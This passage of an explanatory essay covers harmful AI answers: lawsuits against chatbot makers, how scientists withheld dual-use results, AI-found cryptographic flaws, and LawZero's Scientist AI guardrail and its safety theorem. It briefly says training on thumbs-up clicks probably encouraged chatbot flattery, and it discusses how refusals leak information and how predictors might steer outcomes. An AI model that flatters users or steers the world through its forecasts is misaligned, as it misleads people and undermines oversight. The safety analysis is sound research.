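Private suits are also increasing. By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 over harm to consumers, including 30 new ones over a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The number of suits is a poor measure of how often chatbots contribute to violence, because many people can sue over one attack and no plaintiff has yet had to prove the allegations at trial.

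### "Anyone could have looked it up"

OpenAI responded publicly to Joshi's suit by saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet, and had not encouraged anything illegal. Gregory made a similar argument about information that is already public, but used it to show that a criminal law covers too much speech. OpenAI uses it to deny responsibility for one death, and the argument may work for only one of these purposes.

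The availability of the same help elsewhere is usually a weak defence to a charge of aiding and abetting. Suppose a shop assistant sells a kitchen knife to a customer who has just said he will stab his neighbour with it. The assistant can't escape blame by pointing out that the shop next door sells the same knife. Prosecutors don't normally have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help. Agee's claim that the informant would otherwise have lacked the means was therefore stronger than the majority needed, and Gregory's evidence about public sources makes it doubtful.

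In a civil suit over a death, the plaintiff generally has to prove causation. If the gunman would have found the same facts in a few minutes with a search engine and acted in the same way, a different answer from ChatGPT might not have saved anyone. This question of uplift is harder to answer for one person than for a group, because an experiment can compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, but it can't show what one man would have done without the chatbot.

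An oracle can also turn public facts into advice that is not itself public. A search engine may lead the treasurer to twenty pages about bond audits, some out of date. An oracle can choose the relevant ones, apply them to the treasurer's own bank and answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong. How much this adds depends on the task, as it did in the trials of novices. For a short factual question, such as when a building is busy, an oracle may add very little.

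Joshi's strongest reply is that a chatbot that had received months of the gunman's messages might have alerted a person to his plans, which no search engine result or library book would have done. If she can show that a warning was feasible and would probably have worked, it doesn't matter that the facts in the chatbot's answers were public. OpenAI could answer that people who type violent things are rarely about to act, and that reporting many of them to the police would also do harm.

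### Speech, product or both

Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech, not conduct. He thinks treating it as conduct would be worse, because the government could then decide which answers an AI may give. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, puts the people who get hurt first and wants courts to hold the makers accountable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because courts already hold speakers liable for fraud and defamation, and treating ChatGPT as a product wouldn't by itself let legislators ban answers that criticise them.

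Conway's ruling in Garcia's case suggests how a chatbot could be both. She allowed the product defect claims to continue so far as they concerned the app's design, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas its characters expressed, such as an opinion about love. One way to apply her distinction is to ask whether the company could fix the alleged defect without changing what any answer says. Joshi's demand that ChatGPT alert a person passes this test. Her objection to what ChatGPT told the gunman about weapons doesn't, because OpenAI could meet it only by giving a different answer or none.

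The distinction becomes unclear when a chatbot's design affects people only through its answers. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks in training was a design decision, but the flattery it probably encouraged consisted entirely of words. A plaintiff would call the training method a defect. The company could reply that a newspaper also decides what tone its writers should take, and nobody treats that decision as a defect in the physical newspaper.

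Older cases about printed information looked instead at how readers used it. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable. It reasoned that product liability covers physical objects like the book's cover and pages, but not the ideas in the text, and that a publisher has no general duty to check its authors' facts.

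Courts had previously treated aeronautical charts as products, and pilots and their families had won cases over faulty ones. The judges in *Winter* accepted those decisions and compared a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools that guide the user directly. They said the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

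An oracle can supply both kinds of information in a single conversation. If the treasurer asks how bond prices work, the answer resembles the mushroom book. If the treasurer asks for the lowest acceptable price for one bond and enters the number without further thought, the answer is closer to the chart. This fits the earlier rulings on software, where it mattered how much the person carrying out the output still had to decide. But the mushroom hunters also acted directly on what they read, so the comparison with a compass doesn't fully explain why they lost their case.

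How a company describes its oracle could also matter here. The states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". A company that encourages people to rely on its answers as they would on an instrument will find it harder to argue that they should have treated those answers as one opinion among many.

### False answers about people

Defamation law already makes publishers liable for some false statements, so a court can award damages without deciding that an oracle is a product. It still has to decide what the company knew. To win, American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, but the company that runs a chatbot has usually never seen the statement.

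In an early ruling in May 2025, a court in Georgia found for OpenAI. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement, which was untrue. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT warned users that it made mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. A case in which the reader believed such an answer and acted on it would be harder.

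The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its AI tools. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses a theory that Starbuck could prove actual malice using a chatbot's alleged statements about Google, its maker. Those statements would be weak evidence by themselves, because the chatbot could have invented them too. Company emails, or complaints that Google ignored, would be better evidence of what its employees knew. Outside the United States, plaintiffs don't have to overcome the First Amendment, and in 2026 a court in Munich issued an order against Google over false answers.

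## When scientists withhold dual-use results

Courts usually examine a harmful answer after somebody has acted on it. Scientists and journal editors sometimes have to decide beforehand whether to release dual-use results, which can be used for both good and harm.

In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing their work on nuclear chain reactions. A group in Paris published anyway. A year later, Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves and got a discouraging result, probably because of impurities, so they relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, but Fermi's figure could have alerted the Germans to their error.

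Biologists came to the question later. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In 2003, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals agreed that a paper should be changed or not published when its possible harm outweighs its benefits. Editors, who had mainly asked whether a result was correct and important, now also had to consider what readers might do with it.

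### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily from person to person. In 2011, two research groups found that altered versions of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

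The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members valued the main finding because until then nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. But they feared the details would let others make such a strain, so they recommended publishing both papers without the details someone could directly misuse. The medical news site MDedge reports that the board objected to the methods sections.

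The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers while governments looked for a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers paused this kind of work, initially for 60 days and eventually for about a year. In February, the World Health Organization brought the authors together with other experts, who preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. The authors presented new data at the meeting and later revised their manuscripts.

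The board met again on March 29 and 30. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision. The majority gave three main reasons for the change:

- The revised papers no longer seemed to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets.
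- New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his group had been able to explain how few mutations separated circulating viruses from one that could spread this way.
- Countries where the virus circulates might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding useful information from them.

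Unlike the majority, the six members in the minority believed Fouchier's data showed that his altered viruses spread through the air and were about as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance couldn't detect such a virus in time, and looking for laboratory mutations might distract officials from more important natural ones.

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government. It treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export, much as the US government had once treated posting encryption software. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods.

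The board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and new evidence, so its original caution may still have been right. The split vote is more troubling for anyone who hopes to automate such decisions, because a guardrail may have to make a similar one in a second. Eighteen experts had months to think, access to the authors and a classified briefing, and they still disagreed about whether one paper would help somebody make a dangerous virus.

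The board also wanted a system for sharing sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate need for them, and both sides called such a system critical. No workable one existed, so in practice the results could go either to everyone or to almost no one.

### A toxin without its sequence

In October 2013, researchers at California's public health department described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. Available antitoxins did not seem to work against it. The researchers published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence, intending to release it once doctors had a treatment.

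This was a narrower form of withholding than the board had first proposed for the flu papers. Doctors learned that the toxin existed, and only its sequence was withheld. By 2015, other laboratories had published the sequence and found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. To test this, they needed either the bacterium or the information to make the toxin. Withholding a detail can therefore delay the work that would show the detail was safe to release.

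### Questions that reviewers ask

Reviewers have no single official checklist, but most of their arguments concern five questions:

- **Is the information new?** A fact from a textbook adds little, although a new arrangement of old facts may add more.
- **How specific is it?** "This virus could adapt to mammals" is a warning. A list of the changes that would do it is closer to an instruction.
- **How easily could somebody use it?** This depends on the skill and equipment that a reader would need, and so on uplift. The NSABB asked whether data were "immediately enabling".
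- **Can people protect themselves?** A vaccine, an antitoxin or a software fix makes publication safer, if it reaches people in time.
- **Would withholding slow anyone down?** It won't if several groups are about to find the same result, or if a determined reader could work out the missing part.

The NSABB favoured publication by default. It supported withholding only if somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or if the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. Withholding everything with a conceivable harmful use would stop most of microbiology.

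Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* helps explain why removing details sometimes fails. He uses the term for risks from spreading true information. These include data hazards, which come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus; idea hazards, which come from a general idea, even without the details; and attention hazards, which come from pointing people towards something already known. In a 1999 message, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

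Removing the methods from the flu papers would have reduced the data hazard, but newspapers had already reported the idea. Google faced a similar problem in spring 2026 with a more efficient design for breaking a common kind of encryption on a future quantum computer. In *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, the blogger extrasmall0 describes how the company published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the design exists without revealing it. The working paper *The Quantum Cryptanalysis of 2026* (2026) reports that another researcher had independently rediscovered the result by June. If so, withholding the design gained a few months at most, and the announcement may have shortened that time by showing that a better design was possible.

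An oracle can give away an idea by refusing to answer. Suppose somebody lists four approaches to a dangerous task, and the oracle explains why three would fail but refuses to discuss the fourth. The user learns from the refusal which approach to try, which is the same two bits of information a direct answer would give. A developer who wants refusals to reveal nothing therefore has to make the oracle refuse questions about the three failed approaches too.

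### US policy in late 2026

In 2024, the US government combined its rules for dual-use biology and for pathogens that might cause a pandemic into one policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended some federal funding for research that might make a biological agent more dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

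The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28, replaces the 2024 policy and earlier rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the work could also seriously harm society. An independent body must first review research that could lead to such an outcome.

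The definition of serious harm to society can include "an information hazard", so a project's results may count against it even if nothing escapes from the laboratory. But the policy is much weaker on publication than on funding. It suggests that journals consider setting up their own review procedures and that editors consider examining such papers more strictly. The main decision now comes before the experiment, and the NSABB had said in 2012 that people should identify these problems at that stage.

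The policy doesn't prohibit research done entirely on a computer, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A proposal to create the designed agent in a laboratory does fall under the policy. The government thus distinguishes between producing an answer and carrying it out, at least for the research it funds. An oracle could design a more dangerous virus without violating the policy.

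This is a reasonable division if the laboratory is the hardest step and somebody is watching it. The government plans only to monitor how AI and biology interact, through a group convened by the White House. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that AI executives asked Congress in June to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would add a check between a computer's design and a physical virus, and it would also cover people who receive no federal money.

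The new system is still being built. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the independent review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and review procedures are in place. Scientists have had mixed reactions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter rules worry that vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund.

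### Telling the maker first

Computer security has a more settled routine, called coordinated disclosure. Somebody who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. Without a deadline, a maker could leave customers exposed for years to avoid embarrassment or expense.

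Researchers can treat a flaw in a mathematical design in much the same way. An Anthropic researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and announced the attack on a public mailing list when it released its results in July.

The routine works best when one maker can repair the flaw and the repair reaches users quickly. Nobody can protect people from a new flu as quickly as a company can send out a software update. Encryption falls between these cases. Engineers can replace a weak method, but they have to find every machine that uses it, and an adversary who has already stored encrypted messages can read them once an attack becomes practical. Britain's cybersecurity agency expects the most important systems to take until the end of 2030 to move to newer methods, long after a 90-day deadline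 would expire.

### An AI's answer about lattices

Much of the encryption now in use would fail against a large quantum computer. Its main replacements rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on these problems, with results found using unreleased Claude models. One presented a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three strengthened the case for a slower alternative.

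Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, and the cryptographers' own statement give the sequence of events:

1. On November 16, Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government.
2. On November 28, *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back major cryptographic findings, and speculation spread online. Around this time, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry announced a panel to review such findings, the Cryptography Incident Review Group.
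3. On November 30, Anthropic published the papers, and the panel published its assessment.

The significance of Anthropic's attack depends on the distinction between how fast the number of steps grows and how large it is. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, raising n from 256 to 1,024 increases the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change increases the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. Anthropic's attack has this slower growth, which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial.

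But the real formula has a much larger exponent than this example. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The attack also gains its advantage as the components get larger, but the standards become stronger by adding more components of size 256.

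A computer can confirm that a theorem is correct, but that would not have told the people who run banks and hospitals whether to replace their encryption. A true answer could even have made its readers less safe. Someone who saw only that an AI had found a faster attack might have postponed the move to the new standards, and the panel warned that this would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

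The panel recommended continuing the move, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. It expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. Because the papers were public, people outside the panel could check them too. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. Two days later, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

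The process took two weeks and seems to have worked well. It was also voluntary. Anthropic decided when to share the drafts and with whom, and the outside experts had to organise themselves.

### Findings that stayed secret

That same week, governments revealed that AI companies had made other discoveries. On December 2, three US agencies announced that these affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). At a briefing the next day, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery it had learned of was separate from the lattice papers, but would not name the affected methods (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

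In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that users can't develop new attacks on common encryption.

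The criteria help explain why the lattice attack was published and the other weaknesses were withheld. The lattice attack is impractical, and publishing it let cryptographers look for improvements before anyone could use them. The other weaknesses affect systems that people rely on now and that will take years to replace. Still, outsiders can't tell whether secrecy is justified without knowing how practical the attacks are.

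The secrecy has not been complete either. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) describes how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the National Security Agency (NSA) had told its users to remove, and inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He may be wrong, but defenders can't act on a warning unless it contains some information about the threat, and attackers can read it too.

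The US National Security Agency (NSA) is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, limit what users of commercial AI can discover, and give the agency a first look at findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work in the meantime.

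### The case for publishing

Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it in public and failed. If nobody may publish an attack, the absence of published attacks is no longer evidence of safety. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore wants AI companies to share their failures too, including which systems their models failed to break and how hard they tried. A model's long, unsuccessful search for a flaw may be some of the best evidence that a system is strong, but a collection of breakthroughs would leave it out.

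Openness also lets people defend themselves. Soghoian argues that vague warnings have caused panic, and that organisations may rush changes that take important systems offline. The experts who could explain the problem have promised to keep quiet. He also distrusts a process in which a codebreaking agency helps decide which weaknesses to disclose. Industry and independent experts told Geller (2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*) that restrictions on research would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same flaws.

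These arguments are strong reasons to publish that a problem exists, how serious it is and what to do about it, but weaker reasons to publish a working method before a defence is available. If someone else rediscovers the method next year, defenders will still have had a year to prepare, and many criminals who couldn't discover a method can use a published one. But anyone who withholds a result should have to say when they will reconsider. The California researchers tied their decision to a treatment, and software makers get a date. For the current cryptographic findings, no one has publicly set a condition or date.

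### Harmless answers that add up

Governments have long worried about secrets assembled from public pieces. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified information, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. For example, a list of supply ships, a tide table and a notice cancelling sailors' leave may all be public, but together they could show when a fleet will sail.

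The same thing can happen with an oracle's answers. Suppose a stranger asks three questions about the treasurer's bank: which customers have the largest deposits, when each can withdraw them, and what the bank's bonds would sell for today. Each answer may be available in a public filing or a price list. Together, the answers might show that two customers could empty the bank's reserves on Friday. The stranger could use this to start a run, and a guardrail that checked each answer separately would miss the danger.

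Checking every combination of answers is impractical. Twenty answers contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting combinations with what the user already knew. A guardrail can instead track the whole conversation and assess what the next answer would add to it. This helps against users who ask everything in one place, but not against those who spread their questions over several accounts or several companies' oracles. Keeping longer records of everyone's questions would leave honest users with less privacy.

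The classification rule also assumes that somebody has to compile the information. An oracle can do that too, if the stranger asks what the three answers imply together. The dangerous relationship then appears in a single answer, where a guardrail is more likely to catch it and the defence that "anyone could have looked it up" is weakest.

Taken too far, the compilation rule could justify withholding almost anything, since nearly every fact can be combined with others into something dangerous. The government's attempt to stop the 1979 hydrogen bomb article shows this risk. Howard Morland had written it largely from unclassified sources and interviews, and the government's case collapsed after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which another amateur had reached similar conclusions. The attempt also drew far more attention to the article than ordinary publication would have.

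### Reviewing answers instead of papers

The NSABB spent several months on two papers, and the cryptographers spent two weeks on four. An oracle may answer millions of questions a day. If it answers one million and its guardrail sends one in 10,000 to an expert, that makes 100 cases a day. At two hours per case, the company needs 25 experts working full time. Even then, the experts never see the other 999,900 answers, and users whose questions go to an expert wait hours for a reply that normally takes seconds.

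The criteria therefore transfer better than the procedure does. Experts can decide in advance which subjects are dangerous, how much detail is too much and where good defences exist, and developers can train guardrails on those decisions. The experts can then review unusual cases and samples of what the guardrails allowed. This works less well for discoveries, because experts won't have written a rule for a result they didn't expect. The lattice papers came from researchers who knew they were testing a model's cryptographic ability and recognised what it had found. A customer who got the same answer from a commercial oracle might not recognise its importance, or might not want to report it.

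An oracle can refuse one user and answer another, so it could offer something close to the controlled access the NSABB wanted in 2012. For example, a company could let only verified vaccine laboratories ask about mutations, although a laboratory could still leak what it learned.

Unlike a journal that rejects a paper, a company that withholds a result may still be selling a model that can find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to recognise this, since they are restricting their models as well as their findings. Before relying on secrecy, a company should have people who don't know the result try to get it from the models it already sells, using only publicly available hints. If they succeed within a week, keeping the paper secret will delay an attacker by about a week.

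## The Scientist AI argument for a predictor that does not act

Human experts can't review millions of answers a day, so a developer who wants to withhold the dangerous ones needs a system that predicts each answer's consequences. Scientist AI is a design for an oracle that would make these predictions about its own answers. It is also the most detailed attempt so far to build an oracle that doesn't use its answers to pursue goals.

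The design comes from a group around Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable systems safely. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the design, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* added definitions and a theorem, and LawZero announced the paper as a formal safety case.

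Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into the actions available to a system, its goals and its intelligence. They want a highly intelligent system with few available actions and no goals. Earlier research on oracles mostly tried to contain a finished system that might already have goals, but this group wants to train one that never acquires any. They accept that answers have effects, so they want the central component, the predictor, to forecast those effects without favouring any of them, and separate code to decide which answers to release.

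### Recording who said what

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as persuading or selling, and it may learn to imitate those purposes along with the facts. Scientist AI would instead learn from records that software has already rewritten, in a step called contextualisation. Each record takes one of two forms:

- A factual statement gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven result.
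- A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time.

Most text would be recorded as communication acts. If a bank writes "The bank is sound" on its website, the record might read "On 3 March, the bank's website stated that the bank is sound." That record is true even if the bank is about to fail. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

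The claim that the bank is sound becomes a latent variable, meaning a statement whose truth the predictor has to estimate because no record directly settles it. During training, another component, the explainer, proposes latent statements that might explain a record. For the website, it has to include "The bank is sound", and it might add "The bank wants to calm its depositors". The predictor then gives each statement a probability. This trains it to judge claims even in subjects where nearly all the data are things people said. A user can later ask how likely it is that the bank is sound, and should get an estimate of that probability instead of an imitation of what banks say.

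People still have to decide which records count as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas *Safety from Honesty* would store communicated scientific theories as communication acts. The choice matters because the predictor treats factual records as true. The researchers have set requirements for the software that would make this choice, but they haven't yet supplied a finished algorithm.

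### Training towards what the evidence supports

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a set of starting beliefs and the evidence together warrant. Suppose that 90% of banks are sound, and that 90% of sound banks and 80% of unsound ones say on their websites that they are sound. For a bank that says so, the probability that it is sound is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91

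The statement hardly changes the estimate, because unsound banks make it almost as often as sound ones. A measured cash shortage would change it much more. If auditors find shortages at 2% of sound banks and 60% of unsound ones, regardless of what the banks claim on their websites, then finding one at this bank lowers the probability that it is sound to about 25%.

Scientist AI would apply this reasoning to a huge number of statements and possible causal explanations. It would start with a preference for explanations that take fewer words or less code to describe. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so any real predictor would only approximate it. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor. The researchers call an answer honest if it depends on the starting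 beliefs, the data and the limits of the computation, but not on what would happen if somebody received it.

### Taking consequences out of training

LawZero uses the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team to illustrate the danger of rewarding accuracy. The player could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then deliberately playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for this. The dataset is fixed before training starts, and the loss, the updates and the choice between versions must not depend on the effects of released answers.

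The predictor can still learn about consequences. Training may penalise it for misjudging how depositors would react to a forecast, but not for causing a bank run. If somebody records how depositors did react, the record can enter the dataset for a new predictor, so released forecasts can influence later predictors by changing the events that supply their data. The argument assumes that nobody selects the data to bring about some outcome.

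*Safety from Honesty* also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, using symmetry. In one example, a point moves left or right at random along a line, and the published forecast shifts the odds of each step. If the starting beliefs treat left and right alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must too. It can't follow a rule that steers the point from wherever it is to a spot five steps to the right, because the mirror image of that rule would steer it five steps to the left. But it could follow a rule that keeps the point in the middle, since that rule is its own mirror image.

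This definition therefore protects only where the starting beliefs treat different futures as interchangeable. A bank's failure and its survival are not interchangeable in any obvious way. The researchers call the number of useful symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They also acknowledge that the property would be hard to verify by watching a system's answers.

### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

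If a well-informed oracle publishes a 40% chance of a bank run, a reader can infer that the bank was probably already in trouble. The reader learns nothing about the bank's past if an engineer set the published number to 40%, though the number may still frighten depositors. Researchers who study causation call setting a value in this way an intervention and write it as "do".

Scientist AI would treat every released forecast as an intervention. The scaffold can query the predictor about many possible forecasts, and each query changes only its estimates of the future, not its beliefs about the past. A forecast q is consistent if

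q = Q(run | do(published forecast = q))

Here Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the condition for a fixed point, so all three correct forecasts in the bank example (6%, 50% and 94%) would satisfy it.

The scaffold then chooses among the consistent forecasts using criteria that people have written down and audited, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast is consistent, it can release one that comes close. Heitzig observes that the problem of several correct forecasts remains, but in the scaffold instead of the predictor. This helps because people can inspect a written rule more easily than a preference hidden inside a neural network.

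In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested predicting a simulated world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. The newer design instead predicts the system's influence. It therefore needs accurate estimates of what would happen if unpublished forecasts were published, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. One suggestion is to set up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and include the results in the training data.

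### Treating an answer as a candidate action

The guardrail uses the same method to decide whether to release an answer at all. The designers first specify a harmful event, H. The predictor then estimates the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer and if it returns "noprediction" instead. The guardrail compares the two estimates as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

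increase in risk = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

If the increase reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer. A decrease counts as zero.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm on the designers' list. The scaffold withholds it. Someone could use even this probability to judge whether a recipe is worth trying. If we assume that the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, multiplying the odds by about 42.

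The guardrail checks statements and actions in the same way. Lu and Bengio describe how it could check a software patch before an agent installs it. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and other code would compare these estimates with fixed limits. A forecast for depositors would go through the same procedure.

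Measuring risk in log-odds makes the rule strict about rare disasters. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that doubled a one-in-a-million risk (an increase of 0.69) but release one that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 60% (an increase of 0.41). A developer might therefore want to limit the increase in percentage points as well. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true in an emergency.

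Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, far below the threshold α. If these effects accumulate, a risk of 0.01% would grow to about 1.5%. The design therefore has a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. Keeping each answer below α doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe, so a developer would have to show that it does for each deployment. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail could also apply its limit to the highest of a range of harm estimates, then release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

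### The bound on dangerous predictors

Errors in a trained predictor might cause the guardrail to let harmful answers through. *Safety from Honesty* defines a predictor as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering. The probabilities in this test come from the exact posterior, not the predictor.

The main theorem states that

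probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, the researchers group all possible predictors into bands with similar loss:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any stage.

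The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Band | Dangerous predictors per million before training | Increased by training | Dangerous predictors per million after training | Training runs that end in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 0.1 | 10 times | 1 | 5% |
| Medium loss | 1 | 50 times | 50 | 15% |
| Low loss | 0.5 | 20 times | 10 | 80% |

R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. The actual probability is about 16 in a million, which is the average over the bands, weighted by the last column. It can't exceed the bound because no single band does. If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 100% and would rule nothing out.

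The proof is little more than this averaging step. Whether the result is reassuring depends on the size of the two factors. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that both are small.

### Why the factors might be small

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for all of them to be severely harmed. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers present this only as a rough indication, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

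Real errors often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors wrongly treated a certain kind of reassurance as harmless, that one misjudgement could lead each of them to make all 10,000 errors. The argument is also weaker for harms that need only one bad release, such as a working recipe for a toxin.

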